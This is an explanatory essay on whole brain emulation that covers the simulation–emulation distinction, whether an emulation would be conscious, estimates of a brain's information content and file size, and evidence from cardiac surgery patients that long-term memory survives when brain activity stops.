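# Whole brain emulation: how much information it needs and whether the result would be conscious

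## What a brain emulation is and what it would have to match

Whole brain emulation, informally called uploading, is the proposal to copy a particular brain into a computer in enough detail that the copy works as the original did and keeps its memories. Nobody has done it for a human or any other mammal. In May 2026 the Allen Institute, a non-profit research organisation in Seattle, put human emulation a few decades off and reported estimates of three to eight years for a fruit fly and a larval zebrafish. One question is how much data the copy needs, and another is how anyone could tell that it had worked. A third is whether the copy would be conscious, as a stored file or as a running program, and it is not obvious that data or tests could answer it.

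A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, cells that pass signals to one another. A neuron adds up its inputs, and when the total passes a threshold it fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels along its output fibre. The fibre ends at synapses, junctions where one neuron influences another. At most synapses, the spike releases a chemical across a gap of 20 to 30 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre), and the chemical makes the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire. Synapses differ in strength, meaning how large a response a given input produces, and their strength can change with experience, which is called synaptic plasticity. Some of these changes fade quickly. The lasting ones are the leading candidate for the engram, the physical change in a brain that stores a particular memory.

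Information is measured in bits. One bit records a choice between two alternatives, and n bits can distinguish 2ⁿ alternatives. If a synapse could have any of 16 distinguishable strengths, recording its strength would take four bits. Identifying one neuron out of 86 billion takes 37 bits, so recording where a synapse leads can take more space than recording how strong it is.

### Two roadmaps

Most of the field's working definitions come from a workshop that the Future of Humanity Institute held in Oxford on 26 and 27 May 2007, with specialists in computational neuroscience, brain scanning, computing and nanotechnology. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, turned a paper circulated there into a roadmap. They wanted to list the technologies that emulation would need, identify which of its assumptions might be false, and describe experiments that could test them, because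 it is easy to speculate loosely about a technology that exists only in theory.

Its successor, the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, grew out of notes for a magazine-length article. Maximilian Schons, a physician, and Isaak Freeman, a doctoral student, set out to write the article in November 2024 and found that they lacked the basis for half of their claims. The 175-page report appeared as a preprint in October 2025 and reached its final form in January 2026. It covers a worm, the larval zebrafish, the fruit fly, the mouse and the human. The report estimates that fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation. The team hopes to recruit more, and one co-author, Philip Shiu, holds equity in Eon Systems, a company in the field. Both interests could bias the report's assessment of how near the goal is.

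Both documents say a good deal about how to build an emulation but set aside whether it would be conscious. The Oxford workshop avoided theory of mind and personal identity, and the 2025 report leaves out consciousness and the preservation of personality.

### Simulation and emulation

Sandberg and Bostrom borrow the word "emulation" from computing, where one machine can run another's software by imitating its inner workings. They also give a strict definition. Suppose a system has a state x, an update rule f that computes the next state from the present state and the input I, and a function g that turns the state into an output O:

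x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t)).

A computer model has its own state X, rule F and output function G. The model *simulates* the system if, starting from nearly the same state and receiving the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It *emulates* the system if F is also the same rule as f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of states. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction, describing a simulation as matching the outputs without necessarily reproducing the internal causes, and an emulation as matching them by reproducing those causes at a chosen level of biophysical detail.

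A copy of a brain would probably fail the strict test. Even three neurons can behave chaotically, so a tiny initial difference between the copy and the original can grow until they behave differently. But real brains work despite noise, so Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a softer standard, which requires the model's errors to stay smaller than the brain's own noise and the copy to do something the original might well have done.

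Someone who emulates an old computer can choose to work at the level of its processor and memory and ignore the currents in its transistors, because the currents affect the result only through the bits. Emulating a brain requires a similar cut-off, a level below which the details don't matter to what happens above. Sandberg and Bostrom call this scale separation and treat its existence in the brain as an open empirical question. They concede that whole brain emulation is infeasible if no such level exists.

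Zanichelli and colleagues add a minimum standard, the "minimal brain emulation", which has an accurate map of synaptic connections, several cell types, model neurons that at least fire spikes, and timing fine enough to follow the spikes. It must also cover the whole brain, which they first defined as 90 percent of the neurons. The web edition, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, raises that to 95 percent of both the neurons and the brain's volume. The standard is sensible enough for sorting research models, but it looks lax for copying a person, since five percent of a human brain is more than four billion neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues themselves say that meeting the minimum shows nothing about how faithful an emulation is.

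A language model, a program that learns to predict text, can imitate a person without emulating their brain. If trained on one person's diary, it could convincingly reproduce the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood event the diary never mentions, it would most likely give a plausible, made-up answer. An emulation of the writer's brain would contain any memory trace of the event, so it would either recall the event or report having no memory of it. A bigger language model would not help, because the diary contains far less information than is needed to specify the brain that wrote it. Many different brains, with different childhoods, could have written the same pages.

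The example makes emulation look slightly better than it is, because people misremember too. A faithful copy of the writer would make the writer's own mistakes, and would report a false memory with as much conviction as the writer does.

### From a living brain to a running model

Researchers would start by recording as many neurons as they can in the living brain, ideally switching some on or off to see which others respond. They would use part of the recordings to set the model's parameters, the numbers that govern how each model neuron behaves, and keep the rest to test the model later. This step currently yields very little data in humans. Schons, in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, estimates that Neuralink's N1, a current implant, records roughly 300 to 1,200 neurons.

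Technicians preserve the brain after death with chemicals that hold its structure in place. They cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick and image each one, usually with an electron microscope, which is sharp enough to show single synapses. Software then aligns the images and traces every neuron from section to section. It sometimes splits one neuron in two or merges two into one, and people have to correct these errors. According to Schons, this takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fruit fly neuron and 40 hours or more for a complicated mouse neuron. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which, down to single synapses. For a human brain, the images would take up roughly one to three zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes).

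A connectome is static and leaves out the brain's dynamic state, the voltages and chemical concentrations at a given moment. Electron microscopy also shows little about the molecules that determine how strong a synapse is or how readily a neuron fires.

Modellers have to fill that gap when they turn the map into a program. They might use integrate-and-fire neurons, which only sum their inputs and send a pulse when the sum passes a threshold, or equations for the separate ion channels, the pores that let charge into and out of a cell. A detailed model of one neuron can easily have 50,000 adjustable parameters, according to Schons, and several incompatible settings often fit the data.

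Finally, the program needs a body and surroundings, though a short run might do without them. Sandberg and Bostrom describe a simulated body, in simulated surroundings, that turns motor signals into movement and sends sensations back. A robot could replace both. They think a body is important for longer runs because people deprived of sensation or movement show mental deficits within days. There is also the question of whether to copy the spinal cord as well as the brain. Some learned control of movement resides in the cord, so an emulation without the original might spend months of simulated time learning to use its limbs.

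Much of the appeal of emulation is that none of these steps requires anyone to understand how a brain thinks. The roadmap's hypothesis is that a database of the brain's parts, together with the local rules for how their states change, would be enough. A team could therefore succeed completely and still not know how the brain it copied produces consciousness, or whether the copy does.

A "digital twin" of a brain is a related but different project. The University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy of the human brain?* describes the twin as a model of one living person, updated with new measurements as that person's brain changes. The twin's accuracy is limited by what instruments can measure in a living brain. Instruments can record far more of a preserved brain's structure, but that brain no longer changes.

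### Four claims

Discussions of emulation often run together four claims:

1. The file contains the person's memories.
2. The running model behaves as the person would.
3. The running model is conscious.
4. The running model is the same person.

Sandberg and Bostrom list these as separate success criteria and remark that it is not obvious how they depend on one another. An emulation can meet one without meeting the others. A scan might capture every engram while nobody knows the update rules needed to run it. A model might behave like the person without being conscious. Kent (2017) points out in *Replication Ethics* that even if a finite list of functional features accounts for all human behaviour, only someone who already holds a functionalist view of consciousness can conclude from this that an emulation would be conscious. A badly fitted model, on the other hand, might be conscious in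 some way but remember nothing of the person's life.

A conscious copy with all of a person's memories might still be a different person. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule. The twin has the same organisation and the same kind of experiences, but if someone killed Chalmers, he would not survive as the twin. Two beings can therefore have the same organisation without being the same person. Chalmers is unsure whether a person whose brain the scan destroys would survive as the upload, and it is hard to see what measurement of the copy could settle the question. What follows covers memory, behaviour and consciousness, but not identity.

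### Consciousness and computation

Here, a system is conscious if it has subjective experience, meaning that there is something it is like to be that system. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) gives the feeling of a scraped knee and the taste of chocolate as examples. The definition does not include intelligence or skill with words.

Functionalists hold that a mental state is defined by its causal role, meaning what causes it and what it causes. Computational functionalism is the narrower view that these roles are computations and that carrying out the right computation is enough for consciousness, whatever material carries it out. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) attributes much confusion to mixing up the two views. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) defines computational functionalism more strongly, with the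 right computation necessary as well as sufficient, and describes it as mainstream but not the consensus. Only sufficiency matters for emulation. If the right computation is enough, a copy that carries it out would be conscious whether or not something else could be conscious by other means.

Campero and colleagues distinguish two views of what the right computation is. It might depend only on which outputs go with which inputs, or also on the steps in between. If only inputs and outputs matter, a perfect simulation would be conscious, and so would a giant table listing a response to every possible history of inputs. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, think this counts too many systems as conscious. They also require the system's internal mechanisms to match, including how they would respond to interference. If they are right, the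 difference between simulation and emulation matters for consciousness as well as for engineering.

Computational functionalism also doesn't guarantee that a digital computer could be conscious. Campero and colleagues point out that someone who accepts the view could think the computation has to be analog, working with continuous quantities, which would exclude ordinary computers. It is also possible to reject the view and still allow that a digital machine with suitable hardware might be conscious. The most direct opposition to digital consciousness comes from biological theorists, who hold that nothing nonbiological can be conscious. Chalmers, who sides with the functionalists, grants that nobody knows how silicon could give rise to experience but notes that nobody knows how neurons do it either.

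Asking a faithful emulation whether it is conscious would provide almost no evidence either way. The original person, if asked, would have said "I am conscious", and that statement had causes in their brain. The emulation reproduces those causes, so it gives the same answer whether it is conscious, as functionalists hold, or not, as biological theorists hold. Let Y be the emulation answering "yes" and C be its being conscious. P(Y | C) and P(Y | not C) are both close to 1, so by Bayes's rule P(C | Y) is about equal to P(C).

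Shanahan (2015), in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, imagines a digital copy of Giulio Tononi, a neuroscientist whose theory implies that a brain simulated on a conventional computer experiences nothing. Unaware that it is a copy, it would defend the theory and insist that it is conscious, through a chain of causes parallel to Tononi's. A respondent quoted in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people who work on preserving bodies and brains for later revival, made a similar point about survival, saying that a faithful copy of an emulation enthusiast would remain enthusiastic "by definition". *The Epistemic Asymmetry of Consciousness Self-Reports* (2025) uses a formal argument to reach the same result for any system that affirms its own consciousness.

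If a person always claimed to be conscious and their emulation sincerely denies being conscious, the most likely explanation is that the copying went wrong. A "no" would therefore be more informative than a "yes", but about the accuracy of the copy rather than whether it is conscious.

All this assumes that a faithful copy is possible. If consciousness affects what people say and do in a way that no computation can reproduce, a digital copy would eventually behave differently from the original, and behavioural tests might detect the difference. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that anything uncomputable in the brain has no relevant effect on behaviour. If they are right, we couldn't tell a conscious copy from an unconscious one by interviewing it. Chalmers notes that we have no "consciousness meter" either, so any argument about whether the copy is conscious has to rest on a theory of which systems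 are conscious.

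## How much data a copy of a brain would need

Published estimates of how much information a human brain holds run from about 10⁹ bits to 10⁸⁴³² bits. Sandberg and Bostrom collected many of these estimates, which differ mostly because some count what a person can remember and others count the possible settings of the synapses. An early estimate by the mathematician John von Neumann was 10²⁰ bits, which roughly covers every nerve impulse of a lifetime. The size of the file a computer would need to run a copy of a brain is a different number, and it depends on how much detail the copy has to include, which nobody knows yet.

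A byte is eight bits and a gigabyte is a billion bytes. Terabytes, petabytes, exabytes and zettabytes follow, each a thousand times the one before.

### What people remember

Thomas Landauer, a psychologist at Bell Communications Research, estimated the size of human memory from behaviour, without assuming anything about synapses. His 1986 paper in *Cognitive Science* reviewed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words, sentences, nonsense syllables and short passages of music, then took a test minutes to days later. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) explains that the tests often used true-or-false or multiple-choice questions because someone with only a vague memory of the material can still pick the right answer. An intelligent person can also guess some answers without having seen the material, so Landauer often compared people who had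 studied it with people who hadn't, and counted only the difference. He then divided the amount remembered by the time spent studying, and got close to two bits per second for every kind of material.

In a later experiment, people looked at pictures of 2,500 objects over five and a half hours. They then saw pairs of pictures, one old and one of a new kind of object, and picked the old one 92 percent of the time. Landauer had a method for converting such scores into bits. According to *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* (Mollica and Piantadosi, 2019), he imagined that the brain files each picture under a random code, so that a new picture seems familiar only if its code matches one of the 2,500 on file. If people guess whenever both pictures seem familiar, a score of 92 percent means that 16 percent of the new pictures seemed familiar, which would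 happen if there were about 14,000 possible codes. Picking one of 14,000 codes takes 13.8 bits, which is within the 10 to 14 bits per item that Landauer had found. The whole set of pictures comes to about 34,500 bits, or 1.7 bits per second of viewing, which agrees well with Landauer's rate.

Two bits a second, for 16 waking hours a day over 70 years, would add up to about three billion bits. Landauer's total was 1.5 billion, or one billion after allowing for forgetting. Merkle thinks the figure is probably accurate only to within a factor of ten. Even so, it is small, since a billion bits is 125 megabytes.

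Other estimates from behaviour are similar or lower. Mollica and Piantadosi estimated how much information an adult must learn to know English. Their best guess was 12.5 million bits, with bounds of roughly 0.8 and 41 million. Nearly all of this is the meanings of some 40,000 words and idioms, and grammar takes only about 700 bits. A whole language would therefore be about one percent of Landauer's total.

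In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) looked at memory champions to find an upper limit on how fast people can take in information. A shuffled deck of cards has about 2²²⁶ possible orders, and the 2018 world record holder studied one for 12.74 seconds before recalling it correctly, a rate of 18 bits per second. The rate falls over longer periods, and the five-minute record for memorising random binary digits works out at five bits per second. Zheng and Meister take ten bits per second as typical of peak human performance. A person who took in ten bits every second, day and night, for 100 years and forgot nothing would acquire about 3×10¹⁰ bits, or just under four gigabytes.

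All these totals might miss things that people learn but cannot report, such as how to ride a bicycle, which Landauer did not measure. Zheng and Meister partly answer this worry with a well-known experiment on kittens that grew up surrounded by vertical stripes. The experience changed the wiring of the kittens' visual cortex, but it could have taught them only that lines in their world fall within a range of about 40 degrees instead of the full 180, which is log₂(180/40), or about two bits. The example suits their case unusually well because one fact about lines holds everywhere in the visual field. Learning to play the violin may take more bits, and nobody seems to have measured how many.

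Two years after Landauer's paper, Hunter (1988) published a critique in the same journal, *Estimating Human Cognitive Capacities*. Landauer (1988) replied in the same issue with *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities*. Landauer had measured the content that people add to a working brain, not the information needed to specify the brain that holds and uses that content. For example, someone who memorises a shuffled deck gains 226 bits, but to use them the person also has to know what cards are, recognise them by sight, hold a place in the sequence and speak. A copy would need both the content and the brain. Because Landauer's figure was low, Merkle hoped that a machine with human abilities would need little more hardware than existed in 1988, if only somebody knew how to organise it. That may be a reasonable hope for a machine that knows as much as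 a person does, but a copy of a particular person has to reproduce an organisation that already exists.

### What a synapse can hold

Another approach is to estimate the brain's storage capacity from its tissue. If lasting changes in synapses store memories, as most neuroscientists think, the capacity depends on how many synapses the brain has and how many different strengths each one can take. It is hard to decide when two strengths count as different. A synapse's strength could in principle take any value in a range, but if the brain sets it with an error of ten percent, a difference of one percent carries no information.

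*Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity* (Bartol et al., 2015) found a way to measure that error. It used an electron-microscope reconstruction of a piece of rat hippocampus (a brain region involved in forming new memories) that measured 6 by 6 by 5 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) and contained 449 synapses. Most of the synapses sat on spines, tiny bulbs that stick out from a neuron's input branches, and a stronger synapse generally sits on a bigger spine. Occasionally, one output fibre made two synapses on the same input branch of a neuron. Both synapses in such a pair had received the same spikes, and the receiving neuron had responded in the same way around both. If experience sets the size of a synapse, the two should have ended up the same size, and any difference between them shows how imprecise the process is.

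The paired synapses were nearly identical in size. Bartol et al. examined ten pairs from the main sample and seven from two other rats. Within a typical pair, the standard deviation of the spine-head volumes was 8.3 percent of their mean. Small synapses matched as closely as large ones, which is surprising because small synapses transmit less reliably. When one fibre contacted two different branches, most likely belonging to different neurons, the typical variation was 39 percent and the sizes matched no better than those of random pairs.

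The largest spine head in the sample had 60 times the volume of the smallest. Bartol et al. calculated how many distinguishable sizes would fit into that range. They treated each size as a bell curve with a spread of 8.3 percent and let neighbouring curves overlap, provided an ideal observer could tell which of the two a spine came from 69 percent of the time. This gave 26 sizes, each about 17 percent larger than the one before, or log₂(26) = 4.7 bits. The 69 percent threshold is a convention from research on perception. A stricter threshold of 76 percent gives a similar result of 23 sizes and 4.5 bits.

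Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024), in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, reanalysed the main sample without the bell curves. They sorted 288 spine heads by volume and filled bins from the smallest up, starting a new bin whenever the next spine head differed from the smallest in the current bin by more than a typical pair did. This produced 24 bins. If synapses used all 24 sizes equally often, each synapse would hold log₂(24) = 4.59 bits. They use some sizes more than others, which lowers the figure to 4.1 bits.

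The new method is less affected by unusual spines. An earlier study had found a much larger spine head in the same part of the rat hippocampus, and adding that single spine to the data raises the old method's count from 26 sizes to 39, but the new method's only from 24 to 25. The two results are not fully independent, because they come from mostly the same tissue. They are also close partly by luck, since Samavat and colleagues used a larger error (12 percent, from the ten pairs in the main sample), which lowers the count, and a wider range of sizes, which raises it. Their estimate also has a wide margin of error, at 24 sizes give or take five. But because the number of bits is the logarithm of the number of sizes, even the jump from 26 sizes to 39 would add only 0.6 bits per synapse. A greater uncertainty is whether a figure from a few rats, in one part of one brain region, holds throughout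 the human brain.

Bartol et al. measured the size of these synapses, not their strength, and relied on other work showing that the two are correlated. Larger spine heads have larger contact areas and face more vesicles, the packets of chemical that a synapse releases, and both of these correlate with strength. But Samavat and colleagues point out that strength covers several things, including how likely a spike is to release any chemical, how many receptors can detect it, and whether the response grows or fades during a burst of spikes. Two synapses of equal size could differ in any of these. Someone who builds an emulation from images would therefore have to infer strengths from sizes, which would add error to the brain's own.

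Some theorists get much lower figures than 4.7 bits per synapse. Sandberg and Bostrom cite models of networks that store memories as patterns of activity, which can hold slightly less than one bit per synapse, and a model of Purkinje cells, large neurons in the cerebellum, which reaches a quarter of a bit. These figures are compatible with the higher one because they measure how much a network can reliably recall, and memories that share synapses need a lot of redundancy. Copying the network requires the setting of every synapse, whether or not it contributes to anything the person could recall.

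### The physical ceiling

Physics also sets a limit. In 1981 the physicist Jacob Bekenstein derived the largest amount of information that any object of a given size and energy can contain. For a sphere of radius R and total energy E, the limit in bits is

I ≤ 2πRE / (ħc ln 2),

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, c is the speed of light, and E includes the energy locked up in the object's mass. For a brain of 1.5 kilograms in a sphere of 6.7 centimetres, this comes to about 2.6×10⁴² bits.

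Bekenstein's limit would be the same for 1.5 kilograms of any material in a space of that size. The calculation uses nothing about neurons, so it can't indicate how much of the information matters to the mind. It does show that a brain can't contain an infinite amount of information, even though its voltages and concentrations vary continuously. It also rules out the estimate of 10⁸⁴³² bits, which assumes that the brain stores memories as relations between neurons. Sandberg and Bostrom note in a footnote that this estimate far exceeds the limit.

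### A budget for the wiring

A useful estimate starts with the brain's roughly 86 billion neurons and 10¹⁴ synapses. Suppose the file records only where each synapse leads and how strong it is. At 4.7 bits each, the strengths take up 4.7×10¹⁴ bits, or 59 terabytes.

The addresses take up far more. If the file groups synapses by sending neuron, each synapse needs only the receiving neuron's address. At log₂(8.6×10¹⁰) = 36.3 bits each, these addresses come to about 450 terabytes. The total is 41 bits per synapse, or 513 terabytes, and nearly nine-tenths of it records which neurons connect to which. Zheng and Meister put the brain's capacity at about 50 terabytes, but they multiplied the number of synapses by five bits of strength and left the addresses out. Their figure describes how much a brain could store by adjusting existing synapses, which would not be enough information to rebuild the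 brain.

The number of synapses is the least certain input. Merkle mentions estimates from 10¹³ to 10¹⁵. Using 10¹⁵ increases the total tenfold, to 5.1 petabytes.

Other factors make the file smaller. Neurons connect mostly to their neighbours, and a nearby neuron needs a shorter address. Suppose, for illustration, that nine in ten synapses lead to one of the nearest million neurons and the tenth can lead anywhere. A local address then takes 20 bits, and the average address takes 22, including a marker that shows whether it is local.

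Recording the order of each neuron's synapses also wastes space. With 10¹⁴ synapses in the brain, a neuron has about 1,160 on average, and the order in which the file lists them makes no difference. Specifying one of the 1,160! possible orders takes about 8.7 bits per synapse. A programmer can save most of those bits by sorting the addresses and storing only the gap between each one and the next.

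| Assumptions | Bits per synapse | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ synapses, full addresses | 41.0 | 513 terabytes |
| 10¹⁴ synapses, unordered lists | 32.3 | 403 terabytes |
| 10¹⁴ synapses, mostly local wiring | 26.7 | 334 terabytes |
| 10¹⁴ synapses, mostly local wiring and unordered lists | 18.0 | 225 terabytes |
| 10¹⁵ synapses, full addresses | 41.0 | 5.1 petabytes |
| 10¹⁵ synapses, mostly local wiring and unordered lists | 14.7 | 1.8 petabytes |

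Grouping repeated connections would save more space. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that a neuron with 10,000 synapses may have only a few thousand partners, because some pairs of neurons share many synapses. The file could list each partner once, followed by the strengths of the shared synapses.

On the other hand, the budget leaves out much that a working model might need. For example, it omits where each synapse sits on the receiving neuron, which affects what the synapse does. If the model divides each neuron into 10,000 compartments, recording the right one takes another 13.3 bits per synapse, or 166 terabytes in total. Giving each neuron its own set of the 50,000 parameters that a detailed neuron model can have, at one byte each, would take 4.3 petabytes, several times as much as the wiring. If neurons of the same type could share their parameters, they would need only a tiny fraction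 of that space. So the size of the file depends heavily on how much neurons of the same type differ from one another.

John Fiala, a neuroscientist at the Oxford workshop, allowed more space for each synapse. He assigned 48 bits to the synapse's own ID, 36 bits to the ID of each of the two neurons it connects, and 8 bits to its state. At 128 bits per synapse, 10¹⁴ synapses would need 1.6 petabytes, which Sandberg and Bostrom round up to 2×10¹⁶ bits. Much of the extra space is for convenience, since software runs faster when it can find a synapse from either end.

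### Levels of detail

The whole data estimate assumes that the connections between neurons and the strengths of those connections are most of what matters. Sandberg and Bostrom adapted a list of possible levels of detail that Fiala had presented, and estimated the storage needed for most of the levels. Each level from spiking neurons down includes everything in the level above it and adds more detail.

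| Level of detail | What the model records | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| Brain regions | 100,000 regions and the connections between them | 30 megabytes |
| Populations | Average activity of groups of neurons, and their connections | 50 terabytes |
| Spiking neurons | Adds each neuron's firing and the changing state of its synapses | 8 petabytes |
| Electrophysiology | Adds ion channels, ion concentrations, currents and voltages | 10 petabytes |
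| Metabolome | Adds concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters in each compartment | 1 exabyte |
| Proteome | Adds concentrations of proteins and the activity of genes | 10 exabytes |
| Protein complexes | Adds how proteins have joined together and what state they are in | 100 exabytes |
| Distribution of complexes | Adds where in the cell the complexes are | 1 zettabyte |
| Single molecules | Adds the position and velocity of each of 10²⁵ molecules | 310,000 zettabytes |

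The lowest level they list is the quantum level, and they give no figure for it. Even the file for single molecules is about 10¹⁵ times smaller than Bekenstein's limit.

Sandberg and Bostrom's figure for spiking neurons is 16 times the budget's half petabyte, mostly because they assume 10¹⁵ synapses. The rest of the difference comes from giving each synapse eight bytes, four for the address and four for its state, including quantities that change from moment to moment. Four bytes can distinguish only 4.3 billion neurons, fewer than the brain has, so their figure works only if the addresses take advantage of local wiring.

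At the next level of detail, the model simulates ion channels in 10¹⁵ separate compartments, yet the file grows only from 8 to 10 petabytes. The increase is small because Sandberg and Bostrom count ten one-byte quantities per compartment and nothing for the wiring. Adding back four-byte addresses would bring the total to 14 petabytes.

Their appendix lists a similar model, with 10¹¹ neurons, 10,000 compartments per neuron and 14 bytes per compartment, and gives its size as 1.12×10²⁸ bits. Those inputs give 1.12×10¹⁷ bits, which is also 14 petabytes. The printed figure is too large by a factor of 10¹¹, as if someone had multiplied by the number of neurons twice.

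At more detailed levels of emulation, the figures are little more than order-of-magnitude estimates. The exabyte for metabolites, for example, assumes 10¹⁶ compartments with a hundred substances in each and one byte per substance. Sandberg and Bostrom called the entries "quite debatable" but did not think that mattered much for forecasting when computers would be large enough. At the rate memory prices had been falling, a tenfold error would shift the date by about five years.

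They also asked the workshop's participants which level of detail an emulation would need. Most chose a level between spiking neurons and the metabolome, which would take between 8 petabytes and 1 exabyte. Two were more optimistic, and two others thought an emulation might have to include protein complexes and perhaps their positions, at least until researchers understood the basics. Fiala thought that spiking neurons are probably the least detailed level that could capture what is specific to one person's brain, but that some of what neurons compute depends on chemistry at lower levels, such as signalling molecules inside the cell and slow adaptation by proteins. A copy without that chemistry might behave correctly for a few seconds and still fail to learn. The poll was informal and is now almost 20 years old, but even the majority's answers differed by a factor of 125 in storage, much more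 than clever addressing could save. Finding out which level is enough would therefore narrow the estimate of the file's size more than a better count of synapses would.

Zanichelli and colleagues also give a wide range. They estimate that storing a human connectome would take between one petabyte and 100 exabytes, depending on compression, and two or three times that with backups. The upper part of the range is for compressed images of the tissue, which would take up more than two zettabytes before compression. The best compression they cite would shrink these 128-fold, to nearly 20 exabytes, so a one-petabyte file could hardly contain the images. It would have to be something like the list of connections in the budget, and is about twice the size of that list. Many small and medium-sized data centres can already store a petabyte.

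Running the model is harder than storing it, because the computer has to keep reading and changing the file. Fiala estimates that a model that updates every synapse a hundred times a second has to move 256,000 terabytes per second. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom expected that a large computer would soon be able to hold the wiring in its working memory, and that processing speed would be the more serious obstacle. But Zanichelli and colleagues think the main hardware limits for emulating mammalian brains are now memory capacity and the speed at which data can travel between processors.

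### The shortest description of a person

A file can be much bigger than the information needed to recreate it. Some video games, for example, generate an entire landscape from one starting number. A saved game contains that number and whatever the player has built or destroyed, so it can be thousands of times smaller than the landscape in the computer's memory. Recreating the landscape from the saved file also requires the game itself.

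Most of what a working brain model contains is the same for everyone, such as how each kind of ion channel behaves, what types of neuron there are, and roughly which regions connect to which. If there were already a complete model of a generic human brain, a description of one person's brain would only need to include its differences from that model. Computer scientists write the length of the shortest such description as K(B | G), where the description is a program that produces the person's brain B given the generic brain G. K(B | G) can't be much larger than the size of the file for a working model of B, because the program could simply contain that file, but it could be far smaller.

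The length of the description depends on what G already includes. Mollica and Piantadosi found the same effect on a small scale when they estimated how many bits it takes to record the sound of an English word. The average word takes 43 bits with a model that contains only how common each speech sound is, but 16 bits with one that also contains which sounds tend to follow which, over runs of four sounds. The figure falls because the better model leaves less to specify about each word.

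Zheng and Meister argue that the shortest description of a brain would take only about five gigabytes, because everything in a brain came from either the genes or the senses. The human genome has about three billion bases at two bits each, or 0.8 gigabytes, on the generous assumption that every base affects the brain independently. Their tireless learner adds less than four gigabytes over a century. The total is a ten-thousandth of the 50 terabytes they allow for synaptic strengths and a hundred-thousandth of the half petabyte in the budget. They conclude that the brain has plenty of room to store information inefficiently.

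This argument has a gap if the aim is to copy a particular brain, because chance also shapes a brain as it grows. Two neighbouring neurons may be equally suitable targets for a growing fibre, and which one it reaches can depend on random jostling that appears neither in the genome nor in anything the person perceived. Across 10¹⁴ synapses, such accidents could add up to far more than five gigabytes. Any brain with the same genes and memories might be enough, whatever its accidental wiring, but the original's memories are changes to its own wiring. The strengths of its synapses would mean nothing in a brain wired differently, much as a list of page numbers means nothing in a different edition of a book. Somebody would have to work out what the memories are and rewrite them in a form that suits the new brain.

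The figure for experience is also open to doubt. Zheng and Meister estimate that the senses take in about a billion bits per second, which adds up to roughly 400 petabytes over a century. A recipe consisting of a genome and all of that input would be hundreds of times longer than the half-petabyte file it was meant to shorten. Their recipe is shorter only if the brain keeps almost none of the input. They point out that nobody has convincingly proposed how unnoticed input could leave a large amount of information behind. That is a fair point, but it rests on the absence of a theory, and nobody has tested whether the brain keeps so little by comparing the wiring of brains whose histories are known.

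The data describing a person might therefore fit on a memory stick, but nobody can produce it. There is no complete wiring diagram of even one human brain, let alone a generic model from which to measure differences. Nobody can tell what a person remembers by examining their synapses, so nobody could translate memories from one brain's wiring into another's. Researchers also don't know which differences between two brains affect behaviour and which are noise that compression could discard. No general procedure can find the shortest description of an arbitrary file, but this hardly matters in practice because a fairly short description would do.

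Even perfect compression would not make scanning easier. To learn how one person's brain differs from the generic brain, a team would first have to record all of that person's synapses, including the great majority that turn out to be ordinary.

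## Where long-term memories are stored: animal experiments and patients

A preserved brain has no electrical activity, so a scan of it can't record neurons firing. If long-term memories existed only as ongoing patterns of firing, the scan would miss them all, however sharp the images. Heart surgery offers a rough test, because electrical activity in some patients' brains stops almost completely during the operation.

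### Patients with cold brains

Surgeons sometimes have to stop all blood flow to repair the arch of the aorta, the body's largest artery. They cool the patient first, often to 20 °C or below, because a cold brain needs much less oxygen. Doctors call this procedure deep hypothermic circulatory arrest. Cooling also reduces the brain's electrical activity, which doctors can monitor with an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording from electrodes on the scalp.

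Percy, Widman and colleagues (2009), in *Deep Hypothermic Circulatory Arrest in Patients With High Cognitive Needs*, surveyed 29 people with mentally demanding jobs whose circulation had stopped for between 17 and 54 minutes. Each patient, and usually their spouse, answered 21 questions on a scale from 1 (much worse than before the operation) to 5 (much improved), with 3 meaning not much change. The patients' answers averaged 3.01 and the spouses' 3.00. For 21 people who had aortic surgery without circulatory arrest, the averages were 3.09 and 3.03. Answers to the questions about memory also averaged close to 3. However, these are people's impressions, and 16 of the 45 patients who received the questionnaire did not return it. Patients who had done badly may have been less likely to reply.

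Results from formal tests are less encouraging. CTSNet's *Deep Hypothermic Circulatory Arrest Effectively Preserves Neurocognitive Function* summarises a comparison of test scores before and after aortic surgery. At least one ability, in some cases a type of memory, declined in 11 of 29 patients (38 percent) who had circulatory arrest and 13 of 33 (39 percent) who did not. The rates are similar, so the declines were probably due to the surgery rather than the arrest. However, the groups were so small that the comparison might have missed even a 20-percentage-point increase caused by arrest.

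A larger trial, GOT ICE, compared three temperature ranges. According to the American College of Cardiology's *Cognitive Effects During Hypothermic Circulatory Arrest* (2023), patients in every range lost some grey matter and functional connectivity between brain regions. Verbal memory was best preserved in the coldest group. This is the opposite of what one would expect if quieting the brain erased memories, but cold also protects tissue, and the surgeons kept some blood flowing to the brain throughout.

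None of these studies checked whether patients could still recall particular events from their lives. This hardly matters here, because if long-term memory needed continuous brain activity, patients would wake up not recognising their families, which would be obvious without formal testing.

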